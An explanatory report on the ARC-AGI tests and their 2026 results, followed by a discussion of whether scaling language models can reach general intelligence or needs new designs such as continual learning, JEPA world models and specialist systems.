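If scaling gives a language model only a growing collection of skills, the model should do badly on tasks unlike anything in its training data. François Chollet has been building the ARC-AGI tests around such tasks since 2019. He defines intelligence as efficiency in learning, so each test gives the solver very little experience to learn from. The tasks must also be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, maintains the tests and runs a yearly competition.

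The best models now score above 95% on all three ARC-AGI tests. In March 2026, no frontier model had reached 1% on the third. Whether this rise shows a general ability to learn depends on how developers trained the models and on what the tests measure.

### The first two tests

ARC-AGI-1 (2019) consists of puzzles with small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few input grids with their correct outputs, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with red. The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry and the idea that objects persist. People take about 30 seconds on each.

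Chollet expected scaled language models to fail because he thought they retrieve patterns from their training data and interpolate between them. Every puzzle has its own rule, so no memorized answer fits, and each provides only a handful of examples, too few for ordinary statistical learning. The prediction held for five years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Much larger language models brought no breakthrough. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report on its third test, notes that models that don't reason at length before answering still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

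The test stopped being useful once reasoning models did well on it. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with much more computation. Chollet and colleagues now accept that such models have some fluid intelligence, but think they can automate a field only if their pretraining covered the relevant knowledge and the field gives exact feedback on whether an answer is right. They argue that human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in this way. This overstates the difference, since a chemist who knows no contract law can't reason well about contracts either.

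ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) kept the grids but used rules with several steps, and people take about five minutes to solve each task. The best competition entry of 2025 solved 24%. By December the best model had reached 37.6%, or 54% with extra software that refined its answers. ARC Prize (2025) still thought AGI would need new ideas. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 92.5%, which left little room to tell the best models apart.

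Some of this progress probably came from practice on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the reasoning that worked. The private test puzzles are no longer very new to a model that has trained on millions of similar ones. The foundation found a sign of such training in Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC data files represent colours by numbers, and the model correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although its instructions neither gave the colour code nor named the test.

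### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The third test, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. Anyone can play 25 of them. The foundation uses another 55 to test companies' models and keeps the last 55 for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the keys or how to win. In one game, the player has to discover by trial and error that the goal is to reproduce a picture in the corner of the screen by turning a bucket and dipping it in paint. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

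A model earns points for finishing levels in few actions. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on software for playing such games, gives the formula in the official scoring program:

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

Here h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the AI took. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the time a model spends thinking between them does not affect its score. If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, the score is (10/100)², or 1%.

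| AI actions (human baseline: 10) | Ratio h / a | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.11 | 115% (the maximum) |
| 10 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 12 | 0.83 | 69% |
| 20 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 50 | 0.20 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1% |

The last row can't occur in an official run. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so this model would be stopped after 50 actions and score zero.

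Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights run from 1 to 5 and add up to 15. A model that finished only the first level of every game, taking three times as many actions as the baseline, would score (1/9) × (1/15), or 0.7%. A model that scores below 1% may therefore still finish some easy levels, but it almost never gets past them at a reasonable pace.

### Which humans set the standard

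Accounts of the baseline differ. At the launch in March, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described the baseline as the second-best of ten first-time players. According to the 20 April version of the technical report, the foundation ranks everyone who finished a given level by number of actions and takes the upper median, which is third place among four or five finishers. *VISTA* describes the official scoring program in the same way. Among ten finishers, the upper median would be sixth place instead of second, so the April standard is easier for an AI to match.

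A score of 100% corresponds to finishing every level of every game at the pace of a median finisher, which is still better than the average person would do. A typical tester would score less than 100%, because an unfinished level counts as zero and roughly half of those who finish are slower than the median. The foundation also reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of about ten players finished each game completely. It tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games and kept only the games that met this standard.

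### The scores of 2026

Claude Opus 4.6 led at the launch with 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* then examined 160 replays by the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 identified early on that one key turned the bucket and another dipped it, but never combined the two into a plan. Both models also mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris, Frogger or Breakout and wasted moves following the wrong rules. In another game, Opus won the first level while working from the false theory that a click teleported its character. It took a version of this theory into the second level and never recovered.

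The scores then rose quickly. The dates below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and most of the later standard scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (reported by OpenAI) |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
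| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two columns differ in what the model can remember. The standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every action and keeps only the notes it wrote down. The alternative, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, keeps the reasoning between actions and condenses it when it gets too long.

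In the summer, OpenAI complained that the standard set-up put GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage, and showed that two settings in its API raised the score from 7.8% to 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's reply that harnesses made for the test, or containing knowledge of its format, are still not allowed. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, if the company reports them along with the cost. This was a change of position, because in March the foundation had planned to use no harness at all for official scores. It now publishes both kinds of result.

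The adapter seems to make the comparison with people fairer, since people remember their reasoning from one key press to the next. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that memory was its main difficulty. Under the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including the one with no extended reasoning.

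### How GPT-6 Astra played

Astra's notes were unusually compact. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that the model invented a shorthand for each game to record the objects, the rules and the remaining steps. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", gives the player's position, what it is carrying and which way it is facing. Another lists the order in which to extend and retract parts of a mechanism. Astra used this shorthand to turn the effects it noticed into rules for planning. The models that failed in the spring had often noticed the right effects but hadn't turned them into such rules.

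In a separate trial, the testers let Astra write and run programs. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a program to find its way, then added others to handle combat and predict the patrols' movements. It checked the programs' predictions against what happened on the screen.

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had predicted that people would continue to need fewer actions than AI, because even an AI that finished a game would have to explore much more than a person. That is still true of programs that rely on brute force, but frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out a game's rules.

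That is strong evidence against the idea that language models always need far more experience than people to learn something new. But the test counts only experience inside the game. Chollet's formula also includes relevant experience from before the test in the denominator, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar games Astra played in training. The action count also leaves out computation. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted.

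### General improvement, targeted training or a better harness

Three companies passed 96% within ten weeks, with general-purpose models that had also become much better at mathematics and software. We would expect this if the models had improved broadly. In July, ARC Prize similarly attributed Claude Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes evidence for a narrower explanation, which is that Anthropic could have trained Opus 5 on similar games because the format of ARC-AGI-3 was already public when it developed the model. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games. It scored 43.4, statistically tied with Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3, and its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its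 first move when a puzzle used common mechanics, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way.

Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, though the test can't identify the data Anthropic used. It is also only one test of one model, which was still far from solving ARC-AGI-3. The same experiment with Astra or Fable 5.2 would be much more informative, because a model that had learned how to investigate new games should do well on Witness too.

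Smaller models provide another clue. Many of them do very well on the grid puzzles but almost completely fail at the games:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Muse Spark Open | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.4% |

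Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small are almost level on the first two tests and 70 points apart on the third. Different harnesses may explain some of that gap, but the results still make it hard to believe that the puzzles in the first two tests and the games in the third measure a single ability to learn new things. A fairly small model can now master the puzzles. Exploring an unexplained game and remembering what happened appears to require a further ability that the larger models have, which may come from their size, their training or both.

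Specialist systems that can't hold a conversation or explain a tax rule have solved some of the puzzles, which makes it even clearer that solving them doesn't require general intelligence. ARC Prize reported in 2025 that a network with 7 million parameters, far smaller than a language model, had solved about 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. In the 2026 competition, Faisal reports, a model with 76 million parameters and no pretraining scored 35.7% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network. It searches for short rules that reproduce the examples, and solved 13.3% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each.

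Specialized systems can also score well on the games. In a 2025 preview competition, a small network that learned which actions would change the screen won with 12.58% on an early set of three hidden games. That was far more than any frontier model scored at the launch the following March. In the 2026 competition, Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, slightly more than GPT-6.2 Astra scores under the standard harness, though on a different set of private games. A high score is therefore good evidence of generality only if the system wasn't built or trained for the test, and outsiders can't check this for a commercial model.

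The harness explains a large part of the scores, and not only through memory. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) told existing models to work like physicists by writing down the rules of a game as a program, testing the program against what they had seen, and using it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8, helped by Fable 5 on the games where it did badly, reached 99% on the public games, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95%, compared with 13% without the harness. The public games are the easier ones, and the researchers had designed the harness for this test.

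A harness tuned to particular games may also fail on others. Researchers at Duke University built one that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On a different game, the model scored 0% with or without it.

The visual format may also have masked some of the models' ability. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five of the public games, in which short strings of characters replace the grid. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the official test, cleared every level of all five. The comparison isn't exact, because the official games are harder and the text versions require less spatial reasoning. But the models of early 2026 were probably better at working out hidden rules than their scores suggested.

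These explanations are compatible. By July, models could solve the public games when people gave them the method of writing down rules and testing them. By September, Astra was using a similar method without being told to. The foundation had predicted in its technical report that the best ideas from harnesses would be absorbed into the models, as step-by-step reasoning had been with o1. Most likely, developers trained their models on many interactive tasks, and the models learned a way of investigating closed systems with fixed rules that also works on games they have never seen.

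This would be real transfer to unfamiliar tasks, which we wouldn't expect from a system that was only a collection of skills. It would still be narrower than the ability to learn anything a person can learn. It also doesn't settle Chollet's claim that AI reasoning depends on prior knowledge. The games require almost no knowledge of any field, so Astra's success counts against the claim, unless its training included so many games that they had become a familiar field.

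### Why ARC Prize doesn't call this AGI

After the test's launch, Chollet told Fast Company that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. In September, ARC Prize called Astra a step change in the abilities of frontier models and meaningful progress towards generalization. ARC Prize did not call the model AGI, and noted that it had said at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

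Its reasons are that the games have a narrow format, rules that never vary and definite goals, while real problems are more complex and often have no fixed end. The games are also short, with half of all human attempts lasting less than 7.4 minutes, so a perfect score is little evidence that a system could learn a trade over several years. By the foundation's own definition, AGI must be able to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, including skills that take years to learn.

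The foundation announced the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. Four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%. No one won the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, the winner's press release, adds that Chen's system used open-source AI and had no internet access. According to Faisal, the organisers concluded that AI can now work exhaustively through open problems that people have stated formally, and cited the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example.

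The makers of the ARC-AGI tests plan to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It is meant to measure what they call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones. This may be harder to reconcile with the rule that the tasks should be easy for people. Members of the public could solve the grids and the games within minutes, but few of them have ever invented anything important. If most people also fail the new test, a low score will no longer show that a model lacks something every person has.

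## The argument that scaling is not enough and new designs are needed

Unlike the player of an ARC-AGI-3 game, an apprentice electrician learns for years, from a fairly small number of jobs, and still remembers the early ones. Critics of scaling think that abilities like these will stay out of reach for AI systems of the current kind, however large they become. Their arguments usually take the same form:

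1. Human-like general intelligence requires ability X.
2. Systems of the current design can't acquire X, however far developers scale them.
3. So human-like general intelligence requires a new design.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but each is hard to establish. People are our only example of intelligence at this level, so we can't easily tell which of their abilities it requires and which they just happen to have. A system might also replace X with something that works as well, just as aircraft fly without flapping wings. It would then be as intelligent as people but work differently. The second premise covers models that nobody has built, so the failures of existing models can't prove it.

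*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) extends the argument to 23 requirements, such as a connection between words and the things they stand for. Subhomoy Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, argues that progress on one requirement doesn't bring the others, so neither scaling nor any single new design could be enough. The list is meant to contain only what every general intelligence would need, but humans are the only known example, so choosing the requirements takes a lot of guesswork.

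A more practical objection is that scaling is becoming too expensive. In November 2026 a panel of 12 experts reported for Stanford University that new high-quality data was running short and that computation for frontier models cost too much. The panel expects the next advances to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). Sarma and colleagues treat these limits as a separate question, because scaling could keep improving models without ever leading to general intelligence. The improvements haven't stopped so far, since OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen faster in 2026 than before. Even if they never stopped, an argument that models lack a particular ability would still apply.

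Critics most often name four abilities: continual learning, sample efficiency, a model of how the world works, and reliability over long tasks.

### Continual learning

Once a developer releases a language model, its parameters usually stay fixed. The model can use what a customer tells it during a conversation, but the next conversation starts from the same parameters. In an April 2026 interview, Demis Hassabis named continual learning, lasting improvement from experience after training ends, as one of the big things still missing. Versolexis' *Why AGI is bigger than the industrial revolution* has a transcript.

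The obvious remedy, continuing to train the model on whatever it encounters, can damage what the model already knows, because the same parameters store many different things. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Jessy Lin and colleagues measured it in 2025 by teaching a language model new facts and then testing it on general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary training of all the parameters, and by 71% after training with LoRA, a common method that trains only a small set of added parameters.

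The researchers then tried a model with a large bank of memory slots, and updated only the slots that the model used much more for the new facts than for other text. The model learned the facts equally well, and its score on the old questions fell by only 11%. So severe forgetting can be avoided, at least in a small experiment, though the solution involved changing part of the network.

Some reasons for keeping the parameters fixed concern safety and testing rather than the network itself. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day because users had taught it to post racist messages. A company whose models kept learning would have to test every changed copy for new faults.

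Developers instead give the model text to consult. A long context window is the simplest way, but it fills up. If a job involved reading and hearing 100,000 tokens a day, a million-token window would be full after ten days, and a working year of 230 days would fill 23 of them. A harness can extend the model's memory with notes and searchable records. These made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, and they seem to be enough for projects that last days, such as Claude Fable 5.2's operating system.

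However, notes can't hold knowledge that nobody can put into words. In the 1970s, AI researchers asked doctors how they recognized bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules, according to the news site Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. The rules left out everything the doctors couldn't explain. A radiologist who has examined 20,000 scans may see at once that something is wrong without being able to say how she knows. A neural network would store that kind of skill in its parameters. Showing a model old scans would help, but only as many as fit in its context window.

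Retraining fills part of the gap. Developers release new models every few months, and each can learn from material that appeared after the last one. Every copy then improves at once, which no human profession can do. But the new model learns nothing from a firm's private work unless the firm shares it, and a model may repeat the same mistake every day until the next release.

So the second premise is doubtful for continual learning, because developers could let the parameters change and are finding ways to limit the damage this causes. Whether the first premise holds depends on the job. We can infer little from a 27-hour time horizon about trades that take years to learn, where the skills that are hardest to write down probably matter most.

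### Sample efficiency

By the age of 13, a child has heard fewer than 100 million words, according to the organizers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on similar amounts of text. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as much.

The gap is similar for driving. The Transformer article's author needed 50 supervised hours to be eligible for a licence in Florida, while Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions more in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so the cars have had over 130,000 times as much practice on real roads alone. This exaggerates the difference, because the cars drove many of those miles after they were good enough to carry passengers. A learner driver also has about sixteen years' experience of seeing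 and moving.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks these gaps reflect a basic weakness. In a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he said that models generalize dramatically worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He said we would expect the second student to have the better career, but current models are like the first.

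The usual reply is that evolution has already done much of a person's training. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement, which our ancestors depended on for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and both are too recent for evolution to have prepared them. He concludes that people probably have a better way of learning as well as a better starting point.

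Counting words may understate a child's experience. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has received about 2 million bytes a second through the optic nerves:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 10^14 bytes

This is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model contains. LeCun concludes that AI should learn from video, but the figure also suggests that people need more data than the word counts imply. But children born blind receive almost none of this visual data and still learn to speak and reason, so most of it can't be essential for learning to do so.

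In the 2023 BabyLM competition, the winning models trained on at most 100 million words and beat models trained on trillions of words on the competition's tests. A neural network can therefore learn much of English grammar from about as much language as a child hears. But the winning models didn't learn to do what a 13-year-old can do with English, such as follow a long argument or plan a trip.

After training, a model can also learn some new things efficiently, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in *TasteVal* and Astra did on ARC-AGI-3. These results fit Sutskever's claim only if the models had been trained on many similar tasks.

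For convergence in level, a developer can often make up for poor sample efficiency with more data, because it trains a model once and can then run millions of copies. But the extra data doesn't exist for a disease with 200 known patients or a market no company has entered. People would keep an advantage there, even over a model trained on all available text.

### World models and learning from experience

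A world model is an internal model that a person, animal or machine uses to predict what will happen next, especially after its own actions. LeCun thinks that predicting words is a poor way to acquire one, because text leaves out most of what people know about physical things. His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which learns from video in four steps:

1. The system hides part of a video clip, such as a region of the picture over several frames.
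2. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes it. A slowly changing copy of the encoder does the same with the hidden part.
3. Another network, the predictor, estimates the embedding of the hidden part from the embedding of the visible part.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the encoder and predictor to bring this estimate closer to the actual embedding.

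In symbols, if x is the visible part and y the hidden part, training reduces

loss = distance between P(E(x)) and E′(y)

where E is the encoder, E′ its slowly changing copy and P the predictor. The system never has to reconstruct the picture itself. For example, if a car is driving past a tree, a model that predicts every pixel has to guess how each leaf will move. A JEPA can leave the leaves out of its embedding and keep the car's position and speed.

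An encoder could make the prediction perfect simply by producing the same numbers for every clip, but the embeddings would then be useless. The slowly changing copy helps prevent this because the algorithm doesn't adjust it directly to make the prediction easier. In 2025, Randall Balestriero and LeCun proposed a simpler safeguard called LeJEPA, which adds a penalty unless the embeddings of different inputs spread out in a particular way.

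To control a robot, the predictor also needs the robot's next movement as input. The system receives a picture of the goal and computes its embedding. It predicts the results of many possible sequences of movements and picks the one it predicts will end closest to the goal. The robot makes the first movement, and the system repeats the process with a new observation.

Mido Assran and colleagues at Meta tested this in 2025 with V-JEPA 2. They trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. In two laboratories that didn't appear in the recordings, it succeeded in 65% to 80% of its attempts to pick up unfamiliar objects and put them where the goal pictures showed. It took about 16 seconds to plan each movement. Its successor, V-JEPA 2.1 (2026), raised the success rate for grasping by about 20 percentage points.

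These results show that a system can learn useful things about motion from video and then need very little practice with a robot. But the tasks were short, and for longer ones the researchers had to supply pictures of the intermediate goals. The training video was also more than 60 times as long as a four-year-old's waking life, so V-JEPA 2 hasn't solved the problem of sample efficiency.

It is less clear that language models can't acquire world models. Transformer notes that language models have had to build complex representations to predict text as well as they do. Zeng and colleagues had language models write programs for the ARC-AGI-3 games, and those programs were world models that the language models had built themselves. Claude Fable 5.2's results with simulated robots also suggest that language models can do this. Explicit programs suit games with fixed rules better than tasks like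 handling wet cloth or working in a crowded kitchen, so LeCun's design may still prove better for physical work.

LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, hopes to go beyond physical work. A manager who has to launch a product in a new country breaks the goal into steps, then smaller steps, while predicting the effect of each. Supporters of world models suspect that language models are unreliable at long projects because they predict such effects badly. So far, the published results for JEPA systems cover video and robots, not projects of this kind.

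David Silver, who led the development of DeepMind's AlphaGo, and Rich Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human data can teach a system what people already know but not how to go beyond it. Human judges who reward a system for plausible answers may also reject a better idea that they don't understand. Silver and Sutton therefore want AI agents to learn over months or years from the results of their own actions. A health assistant, for example, could learn from changes in a user's sleep and resting heart rate instead of from a rater's opinion of its advice.

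Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated around 100 million more by trial and error. Results in mathematics in 2026 support much of their case, since reinforcement learning took models well beyond imitation. But those models were first trained on an enormous amount of human text, so experience has added to imitation rather than replacing it. Learning from experience is also harder outside mathematics. A proof checker returns a result in seconds, while a patient's heart may take months to change after the patient receives advice, and the change may have other causes.

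### Errors that compound

LeCun has also argued that language models are bound to fail at long tasks. A model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token has some chance, e, of taking the answer off course. Suppose that e is the same at every step, that the steps are independent and that the model can never undo an error. The chance of getting through two steps is then (1 − e) × (1 − e), and the chance of getting through n steps is

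P(success) = (1 − e)^n

If a model has a 1% chance of error at each step, its chance of completing a 100-step task is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps, it is about 0.004%. More scale can lower the error rate but never to zero, so the model will still fail at a long enough task.

Even on these assumptions, better models can make rapid progress. The number of steps a model can take before its chance of success falls to 50% is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises that number from 69 to 690. Toby Ord found in 2025 that METR's early results fitted this kind of curve fairly well, as if a model had the same chance of failing in each minute of work, measured by how long the task takes a human. If that still holds, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has an 80% horizon of just under 9 hours and a 99% horizon of 23 minutes. Such a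 model would be very useful when somebody checks its work, but risky to use unchecked.

The assumption that fails is that errors are permanent. Suppose that a checker catches a share c of the wrong steps, never rejects a correct one, and makes the model repeat each step it rejects. A step passes the check with probability 1 − ec, and it is both wrong and undetected with probability e(1 − c). The error rate among the steps that pass is therefore

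e′ = e(1 − c) / (1 − ec)

With the same 1% error rate, the chances of success become:

| Share of errors caught | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 90% | 90% | 36% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 36% |

Errors still compound, but if the checker misses a tenth as many, the model can complete tasks about ten times as long.

Elliot Meyerson and colleagues took this to an extreme in 2025. They had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the system collected answers from the models until one answer led by a set margin, and it completed the puzzle without an error. The task was simple and the researchers supplied the strategy, so this tested reliability rather than intelligence.

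The proof of the Riemann hypothesis required both. Zvi reports that the original version ran to 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000. If each original line had had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an uncorrected error, the whole proof would have had about a 1 in 36 million chance of being correct. Because Lean checks every step, Claude could find and fix its mistakes.

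A model is at a disadvantage when it has to check its own work. Akshit Sinha and colleagues found in 2025 that models, including larger ones, made more mistakes when their context already contained mistakes they had made. Reasoning models largely avoided the problem. LeCun's formula is therefore a poor guide to tasks with a good checker, but it works better for tasks such as running a negotiation, where an error may go unnoticed or be impossible to undo.

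### What counts as a new design

Sinha's result shows how ambiguous the argument's conclusion is. Making the models larger didn't solve the problem, but training them differently did. Whether that counts as a new design depends on what we compare it with. Nearly all language models use the transformer, a kind of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. It lets each token draw on information from earlier tokens in the context. Developers have kept this basic network while changing much of what surrounds it.

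| Addition | What changed | Basic network |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Training | Transformer |
| Notes and searchable memory | Harness | Transformer |
| Code interpreters and proof checkers | Harness | Transformer |
| Lin and colleagues' memory slots | Part of the network and how it learns | Modified transformer |
| V-JEPA 2 | What the network learns to predict | Transformer |

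Even V-JEPA 2, the best-known alternative to language models, is built from transformers. LeCun disagrees with the rest of the field mainly about what a network should predict and how it should plan.

The critics have been right if "scaling" means training a larger GPT-4 on more text, because the large gains in mathematics also needed reinforcement learning. But if it means building any system that combines a transformer with a lot of computation, nobody has shown that any of the four abilities is out of reach. Gary Marcus has long called for hybrids of neural networks and symbolic programs, which work with explicit rules. A language model that uses a proof checker is such a hybrid, although developers gave the model the checker as a tool instead of redesigning the network around it.

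Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a stricter standard for a new design. Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* quotes a talk in which Altman bets that there is another architecture to find, one that would improve on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time. Nothing in the table meets that standard, except perhaps a future version of the memory slots.

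Altman also recommended using AI to look for the breakthrough. If this works, scaling could lead to general intelligence even if the critics are right that current designs fall short, because scaled-up models could invent a better design. Sarma and colleagues describe the opposite possibility, that current systems cannot invent the architectures that would overcome their limits. The evidence is mixed, since the best models choose experiments well but judge research proposals badly.

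### Combining specialists

Eric Drexler proposed an alternative to a single general system in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that general intelligence could come from a growing collection of AI services, each good at a limited range of tasks. One service would develop new ones, so the collection could learn to do almost anything, although no single service would have general intelligence or goals beyond its task.

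Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, propose a version for language models. They want to train small models that each specialize in one field, and use another small model, the orchestrator, to divide each question among them. If asked to evaluate a new medicine, the orchestrator would send the chemistry to one specialist and the regulations to another, then combine their answers. Only the models needed for a question would run, so the system would use much less energy than a single large model. A firm could also replace its legal model without changing the others.

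The proposal depends on how the specialists learn. Belova and colleagues think that language models reason deeply only in mathematics and programming because those fields already have rigorous concepts and rules. In other fields, they would supply an equivalent structure with knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts. For example, a medical graph might record that drug A blocks enzyme B, and that enzyme B breaks down drug C. A program can follow these two links to generate a question about what happens to a patient who takes both drugs, and the answer that drug C builds up in the body. Many such chains would give the model practice on reasoning problems whose answers are correct if the graph is correct.

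Mathematics and programming have both good checkers and rigorous concepts, so we can't tell from AI's success in them whether the checkers or the concepts matter more. Knowledge graphs would supply a little of both, but somebody has to build them, and Sutton warned in *The Bitter Lesson* against relying on hand-built knowledge of this kind. The orchestrator may also need much of the generality that the proposal was meant to avoid, because it has to understand which fields bear on an unfamiliar problem and notice when two specialists contradict each other.

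Goldfeder and colleagues also favour specialised systems. Marcus's favourite example is AlphaFold 3, which he says in R&D World isn't meant for unrelated tasks such as writing sonnets. Greg Brockman of OpenAI takes the opposite view in the same article. He wants one model for speech, images and text, and says OpenAI pulled back from its video generator, Sora, partly because it lacked the computing power to develop two separate lines of technology.

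The systems of 2026 combine parts of both approaches. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of systems of cooperating agents, accepts that scaling works but argues that each further gain from a single model is harder to get. Developers now use large teams of agents, but these are mostly copies of general-purpose models with different instructions, not Drexler's specialists. Narrow systems such as AlphaFold are still used where the data has little to do with language, and a general model can use them as tools.

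### Who thinks scaling is enough

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published the best-known survey on this question in March 2025 (AAAI, 2025). In it, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Over 60% also expected human-like reasoning to need a large symbolic component, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

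Teun van der Weij writes on LessWrong that the survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) dates the panel's work from summer 2024 to spring 2025, the period in which reasoning models first appeared. The survey therefore mostly reflects what academics thought before the results that now matter most.

A smaller survey from October 2026 suggests that opinion has shifted. The news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers who had published on AI, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% considered current methods sufficient, and 26.2% thought they might be. The two surveys asked different groups different questions, so we can't treat the fall from 76% to 52% as a measured trend. Even a random sample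 of 103 would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The answers also predate the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Surveys of published researchers probably miss many of the people who build frontier models. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the organizers of the AI Impacts survey suspect this of their own sample, because frontier companies publish less than they used to. In the survey's latest results, which appeared in September 2026, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the reported results don't show whether they thought scaling would be enough.

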